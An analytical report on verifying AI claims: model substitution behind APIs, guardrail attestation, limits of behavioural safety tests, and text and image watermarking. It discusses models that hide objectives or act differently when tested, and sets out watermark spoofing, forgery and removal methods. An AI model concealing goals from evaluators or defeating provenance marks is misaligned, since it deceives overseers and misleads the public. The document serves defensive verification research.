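On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the site. It said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a model customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also said it was changing its own policies to prevent such confusion. Neowin reported that the public version later ranked below rivals that were months old.

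Here A was that users had preferred the experimental model's answers, which was true. Many readers understood P to be that the model they could download was among the best in the world. L was that the two models were the same, and Meta controlled whether they were. This is one of the few cases in which a cryptographic certificate would have solved most of the problem. If LMArena had published a hash of the weights it tested, anyone could have compared it with the hash of the downloadable files on the first day. This check would not work for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, because they have no files to hash.

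### Working out which model is answering

Most people use large models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a prompt to a company's servers and get text back. The company may switch to a cheaper model, and a reseller may never have supplied the model it advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. The study found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers.

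They then tested 24 models across three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to special prompts with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.8 percent through Google's official API and about 37 percent through the shadow APIs. Scores for harmful answers ranged from below the official model's to nearly twice its level. A researcher who ran a safety evaluation through one of these services could therefore unknowingly publish a result about the wrong model.

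Zhang and colleagues caution that a drop in accuracy could come from an unreliable service, and that a fingerprint match is evidence, but not proof, of which model is running. A service that passes the test may also change models later.

A dishonest provider can make substitution harder to detect by using the cheap model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that the provider may also recognise an auditor's unusual prompts and send those to the genuine model. It therefore recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

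Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for partial substitution. The auditor sends ordinary prompts and then uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how improbable each returned text is. For each token t, let s be its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. Let H be the surprisal the model would produce on average at that point, and σ² its variance. The score for a response is

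z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Responses from the advertised model should mostly score near zero, and few should exceed 3. But honest providers use different settings, particularly the temperature, which controls how random the text is. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the batch centres on zero. It then counts the responses that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are too many. To set that limit, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine models under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

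The experiments used two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and real responses from commercial services. When a substitute supplied 10 percent of the answers, the method detected it with 200 requests at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent for each of 26 honest services. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. Under the same calibration, two earlier tests, including the rank-based one, never detected the main substitutes when they supplied 10 percent of the answers.

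This test is useful and takes few resources to run, but it has a serious weakness. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform and giving long answers. The test flagged the substitution at most 7 percent of the time, even when the older release supplied a quarter of the answers and the auditor sent 400 requests. An older release is a plausible substitute, and it may lack the safety training that the newer one received before its evaluation.

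The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so ordinary customers can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude. Mei and colleagues count some quantized weights as legitimate, and services running 4-bit versions passed when the answers were short. That may not matter to a customer who wants to know whether they got roughly what they paid for, but it should matter to a regulator relying on a safety certificate, since quantization can change how a model responds to dangerous requests.

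Statistical tests are most useful when the provider won't cooperate, because a cooperative provider can sign each answer inside a TEE or keep records for recomputation. Either method gives much stronger evidence about which weights produced an answer.

### Certifying the filter instead of the model

Proof-of-guardrail, the system in this report's opening example, avoids some of these problems by certifying that the declared filter ran for each answer. Users can still verify this after a developer changes the model behind an agent, and the developer doesn't have to repeat an evaluation. In that respect, it suits a product that changes every week better than a certificate for a past test does.

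A version of the substitution problem appears in the experiments by Jin and colleagues. The guardrail's code ran inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), but it sent each text to an outside service, OpenRouter, to have Llama Guard 3 judge it. The TEE measured the code that made this request but not Llama Guard's weights. Jin and colleagues note that the code can check that it has reached the genuine service, and they leave users to decide whether to trust that service. A user who doesn't would need Llama Guard to run inside the TEE too, which would require a larger and more expensive machine.

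Even when the right filter is used, the proof does not show whether that filter works. Llama Guard missed nearly half of the unsafe items, and 41 percent of the items it flagged were safe. The other guardrail tested, a fact-checker called Loki, caught 81 percent of false answers but also rejected 39 percent of true ones.

Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails considered best practice. They expect researchers to decide which guardrails qualify by testing them on shared benchmarks and trying to break them. This is property attestation again, with the research community as the authority. It seems workable for well-known filters, but the community may take a long time to drop a filter from its list after someone learns how to defeat it.

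### Whether behavioural tests can carry the claim

Suppose the right model took a good test once, with no practice and an honest grader, and the same model now serves users. It may still not behave as it did in the test, because models can act differently when they detect that they are being tested.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and concludes that they increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape human control. Behavioural tests record only what a model does, so a model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model that has none. The paper argues that this limitation undermines much of AI regulation. It accepts that behavioural tests work well for narrower claims, such as whether a model is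 biased in a specified way or has a certain ability.

They propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as results from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which such probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. In their pilot scheme, a verifier would reproduce this and two other kinds of internal evidence inside a TEE, with the pass marks fixed beforehand, and would publish the outcome even if the model failed, which would prevent selective reporting. They think the simpler parts are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

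The strongest objection to their proposal, in their view, is that internal evidence could be just as fragile. A probe can give the same reading every time without measuring what makes the model safe, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. They would require several independent kinds of evidence to agree and, if that doesn't work, narrow the claims that regulators ask for.

The best reply to their main argument is probably that regulators don't need proof of absence. Aviation and medical regulators act on probabilities, and a behavioural test can change a probability without settling the question. Suppose that before testing there is a chance p that a model has a hidden objective, that such a model would pass the test with probability c, and that a model without one always passes. After a pass, the chance of a hidden objective is

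p × c / (p × c + 1 − p).

If p is 10 percent, a pass reduces the chance to about 5 percent when c is 50 percent and leaves it at 10 percent when c is 100 percent.

Seth and Sankarapu's argument is therefore decisive only if models with hidden objectives almost always pass. They reply to the aviation comparison that engineers understand how aircraft fail. Nobody understands frontier AI comparably well, they argue, so a regulator has little basis for assuming that c is much below 100 percent. That seems right at present, but researchers can investigate it by deliberately training models with hidden objectives and counting how many the tests catch. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden-objective failures before release using behavioural tests alone.

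## Watermarks that identify a generator but not an author

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company builds into the text, pictures or sound its models produce. It lets someone trace material to a model after it leaves the company's servers. A watermark usually survives copying because it is in the words or pixels themselves, whereas taking a screenshot strips a Content Credential from a picture. EU law has required AI companies to mark their output since August 2026, and several of the largest now watermark text as well as pictures.

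The attested fact, A, is that the material carries a statistical trace of a generator that used a particular key. People go further and conclude that AI wrote the text, that a certain company's model made the statement, or, if the detector finds nothing, that a human made the material. The linking assumptions behind these claims are easy to break, because anyone can edit marked text, run their own writing through a marked model, or use a model that leaves no mark.

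### Counting green words

A language model writes one token at a time and often picks at random among several suitable ones. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a pattern in those picks. Before each token, the software hashes the previous one, together with a secret key if the company wants to keep the pattern private. It uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The lists depend on the previous token, so "windy" might be green after one word and red after another. The software then adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token, which makes those tokens more likely.

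The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens, g, among the T tokens of the text, and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, and z measures how many standard deviations the count is above that. With a threshold of 4, about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000 would set off the detector by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token passages with a small open model, and the detector caught 98.4 percent of them. Most of the passages it missed gave the model little choice of words, typically because it was reciting memorised text.

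The 3-in-100,000 figure assumes that each token is independent evidence. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written biography that keeps repeating the name gains a green token every time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of words only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that z-scores give more false positives in practice than the theory predicts.

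### SynthID-Text and textGrain

Google uses a different method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic has adopted a version of it for Claude. While the green-list method raises the probability of some words, SynthID-Text draws several candidates from the model's normal probabilities and uses the key to choose among them. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the choice as a tournament. The software calculates a pseudorandom number for each candidate from the key and the preceding tokens. The candidate with the higher number advances in each round, and the overall winner goes into the text. The detector recalculates the numbers for the finished text and averages them.

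In a simplified tournament, two candidate words each get a number that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the word with the higher number wins. In unmarked text, the chosen words' numbers average 0.5. If the candidates are different words, the winner's number is 1 unless both numbers are 0, so the average rises to 0.75. If the model had only one sensible choice, both candidates are the same word and the average stays at 0.5. Over many keys, each word still wins as often as the model would normally have picked it.

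The watermark seems to preserve the quality of the text well. Google compared marked and unmarked Gemini answers across nearly 20 million live responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the open-source version of the watermark on two open models. Marking prose changed it no more than using a different random seed did. Marked code was three percentage points less likely to be correct on one model, with no measurable loss on the other. The detector did little better than chance at recognising marked code.

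A fixed key can make a model's answers to the same prompt too similar, because the key and the preceding words may completely determine the next one. OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits how much of the randomness the watermark can use up. For example, if "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, one key might raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent and another lower it to 30 percent. This weakens the signal, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) analyses how best to detect it.

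### Marks in pictures

An image watermark consists of pixel changes too small to see. Some methods add it while the model generates the picture. Others, including Google's SynthID for images, use a neural network to add it to the finished picture. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Pixel Seal, a Meta system that hides 256 bits in a picture. The decoder recovered an average of 99.9 percent of the bits from 500 marked images and 50.2 percent from the unmarked versions, about the same as guessing. They counted a picture as marked if the decoder got more than 75 percent of the bits right.

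### The EU duty and access to detectors

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Those already on the EU market had until 2 December, as Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes an exemption for AI that only provides an "assistive function for standard editing".

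The Act doesn't specify watermarks. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice that accepts watermarking as one technique and commits them to providing detection. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that one of the code's co-chairs said marking would reduce quality only in very short texts. After discussions with major providers, the co-chair put the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

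Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 7 October 2026, so anyone can now check a picture, video or sound recording for the mark. The detector also recognises marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID marks (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*).

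Text is much harder for the public to check. Anthropic watermarks text from all its current models worldwide, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, but restricts the detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, and to some companies that have to check their own output. OpenAI announced in October that it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex, by default in the EU, and let companies that build on its models decide whether to mark theirs. Only approved researchers and institutions can use OpenAI's detector.

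Anthropic says that its watermark carries no information about the user. That matches the published SynthID-Text method, but outsiders can't confirm the claim. As Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday point out, a company that secretly gave each customer a different key could find out who produced a text by trying all the keys, without putting anything extra in the text. No outside test could distinguish separate keys from a single shared key, so checking the claim would take an independent audit of how the company manages its keys.

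### Human work with an AI mark

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a detected mark shows Claude was probably involved at some point, but can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". If Claude only corrects the punctuation in a letter, the corrections may be too few to detect. But if Claude translates a politician's speech, it chooses every word of the translation, so the whole text carries the mark even though every idea came from the politician or a speechwriter. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up their own drafts could give those drafts an AI signature.

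Whether AI wrote a text therefore also depends on what the user gave the model, which only the user and perhaps the company know. CREATe finds it reasonable, at scale, for a watermark not to distinguish text that Claude generated entirely from text it contributed to. This is reasonable for a label that means "AI was involved", but a teacher deciding whether a student cheated needs to know how much of the work the student did.

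The problem may be worse for pictures than for text, where only the words that the model chose carry the signal. Simons writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file, but also describes Google's detector as checking whether AI created or edited it. Suppose a photographer uses an AI editor to remove a lamp post from a genuine photograph of a protest. If the editor adds its watermark to the finished picture, the mark may cover the crowd as well as the spot where the lamp post was.

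A government that wanted to discredit the photograph could deliberately edit a copy in this way, circulate it, and invite journalists to run Google's detector, which would correctly detect the watermark. The photographer's best defence would be the unmarked original, preferably with a camera signature from before the edit. There don't seem to be any published figures on how often detectors flag genuine photographs for this reason. Nemecek, He and colleagues also cite research that transplanted marks in open-source watermarking tools, so an attacker may not always need an AI editor.

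### Changing what a marked text means

To conclude that a company's model made a statement, a reader also has to assume that nobody has changed the words since. Suppose a chatbot writes a 200-token passage saying that a medicine is safe. With γ = 0.5 and 140 green tokens, the score is

z = (140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7.

Someone then edits five words so that the passage says the medicine is dangerous. If each list depends only on the word before it, an edit can change the colour of the edited word and the next one. Five edits therefore affect at most ten words (counting each word as one token). At worst, all ten were green and become red, which lowers g to 130 and z to 4.2, and the detector still attributes the passage to the company's model.

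On average the drop is much smaller. About seven of the ten affected words would have been green before the edit and about five after it, so z would be around 5.4. The editor doesn't need a key, special software or access to the detector.

In what researchers call piggyback spoofing, an attacker edits a model's watermarked text to change its meaning while the watermark remains detectable. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which edits turn a model's praise into a highly negative critique. The attack works because designers want watermarks to survive an honest user's light editing, and a watermark that does will often survive malicious editing too.

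It doesn't help much to make each list depend on more of the preceding words, an option discussed in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). If the list depended on four words, five edits could affect up to 25 words and lower z to 2.1 in the worst case. But on average the text would lose only about five green words, leaving z at 4.9. Most malicious edits would still pass, and honest paraphrases would weaken the watermark more than before.

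### Learning to imitate the mark

Other attackers put the mark on text that the company's model never produced. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes a 2023 attack that worked out the green and red lists of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method. With δ = 2, the method multiplies the probability of a green word relative to a red one by e², or about 7.4. An attacker who collects enough marked text can detect a difference this large, at least after common words.

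A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 possible lists if each depends on one preceding token, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ if each depends on four, which is too many to learn one by one. *DITTO* (2025) instead trains another model on the marked model's outputs, and the new model picks up the watermark pattern. Companies had seen this side effect as useful because it could reveal that a rival had trained on their models' text. *DITTO* uses it to make text appear to come from those companies' models when it doesn't. The attack worked against both green-list methods and methods that, like SynthID-Text, change only how the model samples. The attacker could also strengthen the forged signal without a noticeable loss of quality.

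The attacker in DITTO needs only the model's ordinary outputs, so keeping the detector private doesn't stop this attack. Keeping it private does help against a third approach described in *RLSpoofer* (2026), in which a forger queries the detector, usually many times, to find text that passes. Google bars bulk queries to its public detector, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

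Security and accountability conflict here. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday want companies to offer detectors that report a confidence score, so that outsiders can test how well watermarks withstand editing. But a forger could use the same score to check whether each change had helped. Giving only vetted auditors access to the scores seems a sensible compromise, but people accused of using AI would then be unable to check their own text.

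According to a study for the European Commission (2026), a watermark's reliability depends partly on how hard it is to learn and forge. Outsiders can measure that difficulty for published methods but not for deployed versions, because companies keep the settings and keys secret.

### When the detector finds nothing

Removing a mark takes less skill than forging one. Rewriting, translating or truncating a text weakens its watermark. In OpenAI's tests, replacing 10 percent of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing 25 percent cut it to 17 percent, according to 樊's (2026) China Science Daily report, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. For pictures, Nemecek, He and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. According to The Next Web (2026), Claude's mark catches only people who aren't deliberately evading it.

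A mark can also be missing for many innocent reasons. The text may be too short, the model may have had few words to choose from, or the developer may not watermark at all. One survey cited by Nemecek, He and colleagues found adequate watermarking in only 38 percent of AI image generators. The EU duty should raise that figure, but people can still run older open models on their own computers.

Suppose a teacher thinks that AI wrote half of a pile of essays. Of the AI essays, 60 percent still carry an intact mark, and the detector catches 80 percent of those. That 80 percent is about what OpenAI reports for 200-token passages on psychology when it aims for a 1 percent false-positive rate. The detector then catches 48 percent of all the AI essays, and a clean result lowers the chance that AI wrote an essay only from 50 to

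0.5 × 0.52 / (0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 34 percent.

A positive result is stronger evidence, but its strength depends on how common marked text is. If 500 of a university's 10,000 essays carry an intact mark, the same detector flags 400 of them and about 95 of the other 9,500, so almost one in five flagged essays is a false alarm. A stricter threshold with a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000 would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, but it would miss more marked essays.

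In 2024, OpenAI gave this problem as one reason for withholding an earlier text watermark. Another was the burden on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for help with writing. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI has published some detection rates, but The Next Web found in August that Anthropic had published neither false-positive nor false-negative rates for Claude's mark.

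### Tying the mark to the content

A company could guard against the five-word edit by signing the exact text. But people rarely copy a separate signature file along with a quotation, and hiding the signature inside the text only works if the text is long enough. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so it would need about 1,000 words if the text could hide one bit in every two words. Any edit, even an honest correction, would also break the signature. Signing might suit contracts or official reports, which people pass on unchanged.

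If a picture's watermark leads to a stored credential, software can compare the picture with that record. The comparison has to allow for compression and resizing, so it can't use an ordinary hash. Attackers can exploit that tolerance. Nemecek, He and colleagues cite research in which specially made pictures matched another picture's record and were assigned its history.

Some researchers want the mark to survive changes of wording but break when the meaning changes. The 2025 defence against piggyback spoofing uses a separate model, trained to recognise changes of meaning and ignore harmless rewording, and the watermark depends on that model's output for the text. If reversing the meaning of the medicine passage changed the green lists throughout, the edited version would have about 100 green words and a z near zero. But the watermark becomes only as reliable as the model that detects changes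 of meaning. Changing a dose from 10 milligrams to 100 alters one number in a long passage, but it could matter more than rewriting all the other sentences.

Companies could also log what their models produce. According to mvidmar, a personal newsletter, the second draft of the EU code said that "No single active marking technique suffices" and called for central logging or fingerprinting alongside watermarks and metadata. With a full log, a company could find the original passage about the medicine and show which five words someone had changed. It could also check whether the model had written a damaging statement as dialogue for a novel, context that no watermark records.

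A company's searchable archive of its model's conversations is probably the best evidence of what the model said, but it requires the company to store its users' private conversations. Keeping only fingerprints would be less intrusive but would not preserve the wording. The company would also control the evidence in disputes about its own model, and outsiders would struggle to show that an entry was missing, as they would with a data centre's logs.

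### When the credential and the watermark disagree

Checking a picture's watermark together with its signed credential requires no new archive, and an experiment by Nemecek, He and colleagues showed why it could be worthwhile. They marked 500 AI-generated images with Pixel Seal and signed each one with a credential that recorded only an edit in a photo editor. The credentials were valid because C2PA's rules don't require the signer to disclose that AI generated a picture. When the researchers submitted one of the images to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking site, the site described it as human-edited. The only warning was that the certificate came from an unfamiliar issuer, since the researchers had made it themselves. A signature from commercial editing software would have avoided that warning. A watermark detector would have identified the same picture as AI-generated.

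Their joint check raises an alarm if a picture has both an AI watermark and a valid credential that doesn't mention AI. It sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including ones the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. No deployed system they knew of made this comparison, although it needs only two existing tools and a few simple rules. The check might also have exposed the picture of a flying pug that the Nikon camera signed, if the generator had watermarked it and the watermark had survived the conversion to Nikon's raw format.

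The perfect score came from a test of 3,500 AI-generated images and no genuine photographs, so it does not show how often the check would raise a false alarm. Of those images, 500 had neither a watermark nor a credential. The check was counted as correct for putting them in a group with no signals, even though it had not identified them as AI-generated. A photojournalist who removed dust spots with an AI tool and signed the result as an ordinary edit could produce the same combination of signals as the forger, so anyone who sees an alarm should ask for the original file before calling the picture fake.

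A forger can also remove the watermark before signing. The joint check would then find a valid credential and no watermark to contradict it. Nemecek, He and colleagues consider this arguably more dangerous than the contradiction they set out to detect.

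## Which designs close the gap, and what each still assumes

Fooling both a watermark detector and a credential checker takes a forger more work than fooling either one alone. Requiring both checks is one of several techniques available to designers, most of which are useful in more than one of the seven cases. In the table below, "cheapest remedy" means the cheapest change that would make a real difference, and the last column lists the problems it would leave.

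| Case | Claim | Attested fact | Linking assumption | Failure | Cheapest remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed photographs | The picture shows a real scene | A certified camera's key signed this file | The camera signs only its own sensor's data, and the lens faced a real scene | False input | Stop the camera from signing imported files | Photographs of screens, staged scenes |
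| Chip location | No restricted company is using the chip | A device with the chip's key answered within T milliseconds | The key exists only in that chip, and the chip's location shows who uses it | Stand-in, bypass | Signed pings, with inspections to follow up leads | Remote rental through front companies |
| TEE reports | The operator can't read or alter the work | Certified keys signed these measurements | The keys are still inside the chips doing the work | Stand-in | Accept only processors on a list of guarded machines | Operators who attack their own machines |
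| Data-centre records | Nobody ran a large unreported training job | The recorded jobs reproduce the recorded results | The records cover all the work | Bypass | Compare the declared work with the chips' capacity | Hidden work within the margin of error, undeclared sites |
| Signed weights | The model is safe to use | A known signer signed these files | The training data and tests were good, and the user runs what the developer tested | False input, later change | Test again after every conversion | Backdoors whose triggers the test omits |
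| Evaluation certificates | The model people use passed a good safety test | A model with this hash got this score | The same model serves users, the test was good, and the developer hid no failed attempts | Stand-in, later change, bypass | Publish the tested model's hash and every attempt | Models that behave differently under test |
| Watermarks | The company's model made this statement | The material carries the mark of a generator that used this key | Nobody changed the content or imitated the mark | False input, later change, bypass | Say only that the model was probably involved | Edited, forged and unmarked material |

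### Where the cases differ

The prover is the likely cheater in only some of these schemes. A data-centre operator under a treaty is the main suspect, and a developer selling a model has a reason to exaggerate its test results. But a company that watermarks its text usually wants the mark to be accurate, and the attackers are people who edit or imitate the text later. Most developers who sign weights are in a similar position. An honest prover's signature gives the verifier useful information, but a suspect's signature on their own records mainly stops them from changing those records later, and someone else still has to check whether the records are true. Similarly, a TEE report may be good enough for a customer of a large cloud company but nearly worthless to an inspector whose suspect owns the server.

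Some claims are about files, and comparing two hashes can settle them, as it could have in the Llama 4 Maverick dispute. A chip's location and a scene in front of a lens are physical facts, and a verifier has to infer them from instruments whose readings someone might manipulate. Safety claims are hard to verify because they cover what a model will do with inputs nobody has tried yet, so a better instrument helps only if it measures something that predicts behaviour.

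Omissions matter very little to a newspaper checking one photograph, since it doesn't need to know about the others. But an inspector who wants to rule out secret training needs to account for every chip. Evaluations also depend on complete records, because a pass is much less impressive if the developer has hidden 26 failures. So much AI material is unmarked that a missing watermark is weak evidence of human work.

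### Eight design patterns

The easiest design is to state only the attested fact. A picture could carry the label "signed by this camera" instead of a badge that viewers may take to mean "real". This doesn't stop any attack, but it discourages the mistaken inference behind all four failures. The drawback is mostly commercial, because the accurate label sounds less impressive. It also doesn't help people who still have to judge the larger claim, such as a teacher deciding whether a student cheated.

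Measuring closer to the property being certified makes it harder to supply false input. A camera maker can sign images at the sensor instead of the main processor, and a user can test the quantized model instead of relying on tests of the original. The first requires new hardware, and the second requires repeated testing. Moving the measurement closer can't help with a staged scene, because the sensor is already as close to the scene as it can get.

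A verifier can guard against stand-ins by tying the evidence to a particular device, place and time. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a thorough version of this for AI agents that take risky actions. For example, before an agent deploys new software, a central hub issues a random identifier for that request. The agent then collects statements, signed by separate services, that the software passed its tests, that two people approved it, and that a scan found no serious vulnerabilities. Each signature covers the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't present last week's test result or one for another program. Collecting the statements takes time, which Salfeld-Nebgen concedes may be disproportionate for routine actions. The hub can also verify only that the testing service signed the statement, not that the statement is true. Similarly, evidence about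 a rented chip could correctly identify the chip, its location and the time even while a restricted company was using it.

Each check can also use the output of the previous one, which exposes changes and substitutions between steps. In Salfeld-Nebgen's system, a completed action produces a signed receipt that a later action can require. For a patient transferring from another clinic, the hub could refuse a prescription until it had the receipt for the release of the patient's medical records. But a legitimate change to an early step invalidates everything after it, so a developer who corrected a spelling mistake in a system prompt might have to repeat a whole evaluation. Chaining also preserves an error in the first step, so a perfect chain of records would not reveal poisoned training data.

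Detecting bypass requires accounting for everything that could avoid the measuring point. An inspector compares declared work with the chips' total capacity, and an auditor numbers every test run so that missing runs are visible. This can be expensive because someone has to establish the total independently. It can't work for watermarks because nobody can count all the text that people generate on their own computers.

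A second channel helps if an adversary would find it hard or expensive to feed both channels consistent false inputs. Examples include comparing a photograph with a depth reading, and Cankaya's sealed room with its three separately trusted machines. Cankaya wants the machines to have independently sourced parts and share little code, because a flaw common to all three would defeat the comparison. This design requires extra equipment, and someone must investigate when honest channels disagree. It fails when one trick works on both channels, as a solid model of a scene can with a camera and a depth sensor.

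Random rechecks can find later changes and false records with a small fraction of the work of checking everything. The prover has to keep the old records, but Cankaya points out that this also lets a verifier examine them again with better software. A cheater therefore has to guess which tricks future software will miss. But random checks will probably miss a single harmful act among millions of harmless ones, and they can't catch activity that was never recorded.

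Finally, designers should plan revocation before they need it, because it helps with any of the four failures once the failure is discovered. Short expiry times reduce the need for live revocation queries but make signers renew their certificates more often. Neither revocation nor expiry does much for someone who has already seen a forged picture and has no reason to check it again.

### A design for one claim

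Combining these patterns can produce fairly strong evidence for a narrow claim. Suppose users want to know that the model answering them is the one that passed safety test T. A design could work as follows:

1. Weights: the developer publishes h, a hash of the weights, tokenizer, system prompt, sampling settings and filters.
2. Test: an auditor sends encrypted questions and a run number into a TEE. The TEE tests the model and signs a result containing h, a hash of T, the score and the run number.
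3. Approval: if the score is high enough, the auditor signs a statement that h has passed T. The statement contains a hash of the test result and an expiry date, and the auditor publishes it in a log that also lists the failed runs.
4. Server: the server starts from approved software containing h and refuses to load anything that doesn't match. It creates a signing key inside its TEE and puts the public half in its quote, along with the software's measurement. The user's software checks that the quote came from a processor on a list of guarded machines.
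5. Answer: the server uses its key to sign a hash of the question, the response and the user's nonce.

The user's software follows the bindings from the answer back to the test result. The signature on the answer leads to the key in the quote, the quote leads to h, and the auditor's statement connects h to the result of T. If the company loads a different model, its hash won't match h. If it presents another model's test result, the hash in the auditor's statement won't match h either.

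The first step covers more than the weights because companies can change a model's behaviour without altering them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users and is not publicly disclosed. A new safety filter or a rule that sends some questions to another model can qualify. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) likewise proposes binding the model, the sampling and filtering rules, the serving code and the time in one attestation.

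Researchers have built or described most of the other parts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a public log like the one in the third step. A government agency has to publish the approved configuration there in advance so that it can't redefine "correct" afterwards. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a server much like the one in the fourth step. Its startup software checks the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration against hashes fixed in the attested software, and it starts the model only after verifying the GPU. Users don't have to examine the GPU's evidence themselves, but they have to trust the startup software to check it properly.

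For the last step, *KNOX* (2026) proposes signed records that tie each output to an input and a hash of the weights. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* reports a small experiment with a similar binding, in which an attacker could not replace an outcome and keep a valid attestation quote. The experiment used synthetic records and a stand-in for the model's hash. According to the paper, such a binding ties an outcome to the attested machine but does not show that the model could have given no other answer. That limitation seems acceptable here, since users want to know which model answered, not whether it would give the same answer again.

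Each of the five steps is a link that can fail. If each has a 95 percent chance of holding and the failures are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

A user who is 95 percent confident in each part should therefore be only 77 percent confident in the whole. To reach 95 percent for the whole, each part would have to be about 99 percent reliable.

Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the failures are independent. If one key signs the test result, the auditor's statement and the server's quote, anyone who steals it can forge all three and make them agree. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance that all five links hold could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. Sharing a key could raise that chance toward the upper figure, which applies when the links always fail together, but it usually also puts the key in more places. If five systems each keep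 a copy and each has a 5 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that no copy leaks is again 77 percent, and any leak now exposes every link that uses the key.

Cross-checks also lose their value when they rely on the same key. Two independent checks that each miss 5 percent of forgeries would together miss only 0.25 percent. But if both accept signatures from the same stolen key, the second adds no protection. The design above has a milder version of this problem, because the TEEs used for testing and serving may both depend on Intel's root certificate. Using TEEs from different manufacturers would help, although the same physical attack might work on both.

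Customers can get a second channel by testing the service from outside. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, found that model equality testing is the only defence against a dishonest provider that a customer can run alone. It compares the service's answers with answers from the genuine weights. Using about ten samples per prompt, it detected a range of distortions with a median probability of 77.4 percent. If every failure of the five links were a substitution that the test could detect at that rate, the chance of an undetected failure would fall from about 23 percent to about 5 percent. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, so they can only look for changes over time. The auditor could help by generating reference answers from the genuine weights inside the TEE.

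The company could still serve approved answers to users who check and cheaper answers to everyone else. Software that rejected every unsigned answer by default would make this harder, but the company often writes the app that would do the checking. A separate browser extension or an independent app would be better, though no checking software would make up for a poor test.

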